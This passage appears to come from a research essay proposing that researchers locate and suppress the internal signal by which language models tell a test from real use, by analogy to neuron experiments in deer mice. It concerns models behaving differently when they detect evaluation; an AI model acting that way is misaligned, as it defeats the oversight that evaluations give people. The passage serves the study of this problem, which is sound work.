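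Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it reads, using the deer mouse experiments as a pattern. Baier and colleagues first checked whether both species detected the disc equally well, then switched neurons on and off in the region where the species differed. With two language models, researchers could find the internal signal that distinguishes a test from real use, check whether the scenario triggers it equally in both, and then suppress it to see whether either model's rate changes. This requires access to the models' internals, which outside testers often lack. Researchers would also have to establish that the signal means the same thing in both models, since models trained separately may represent "this is a test" differently.
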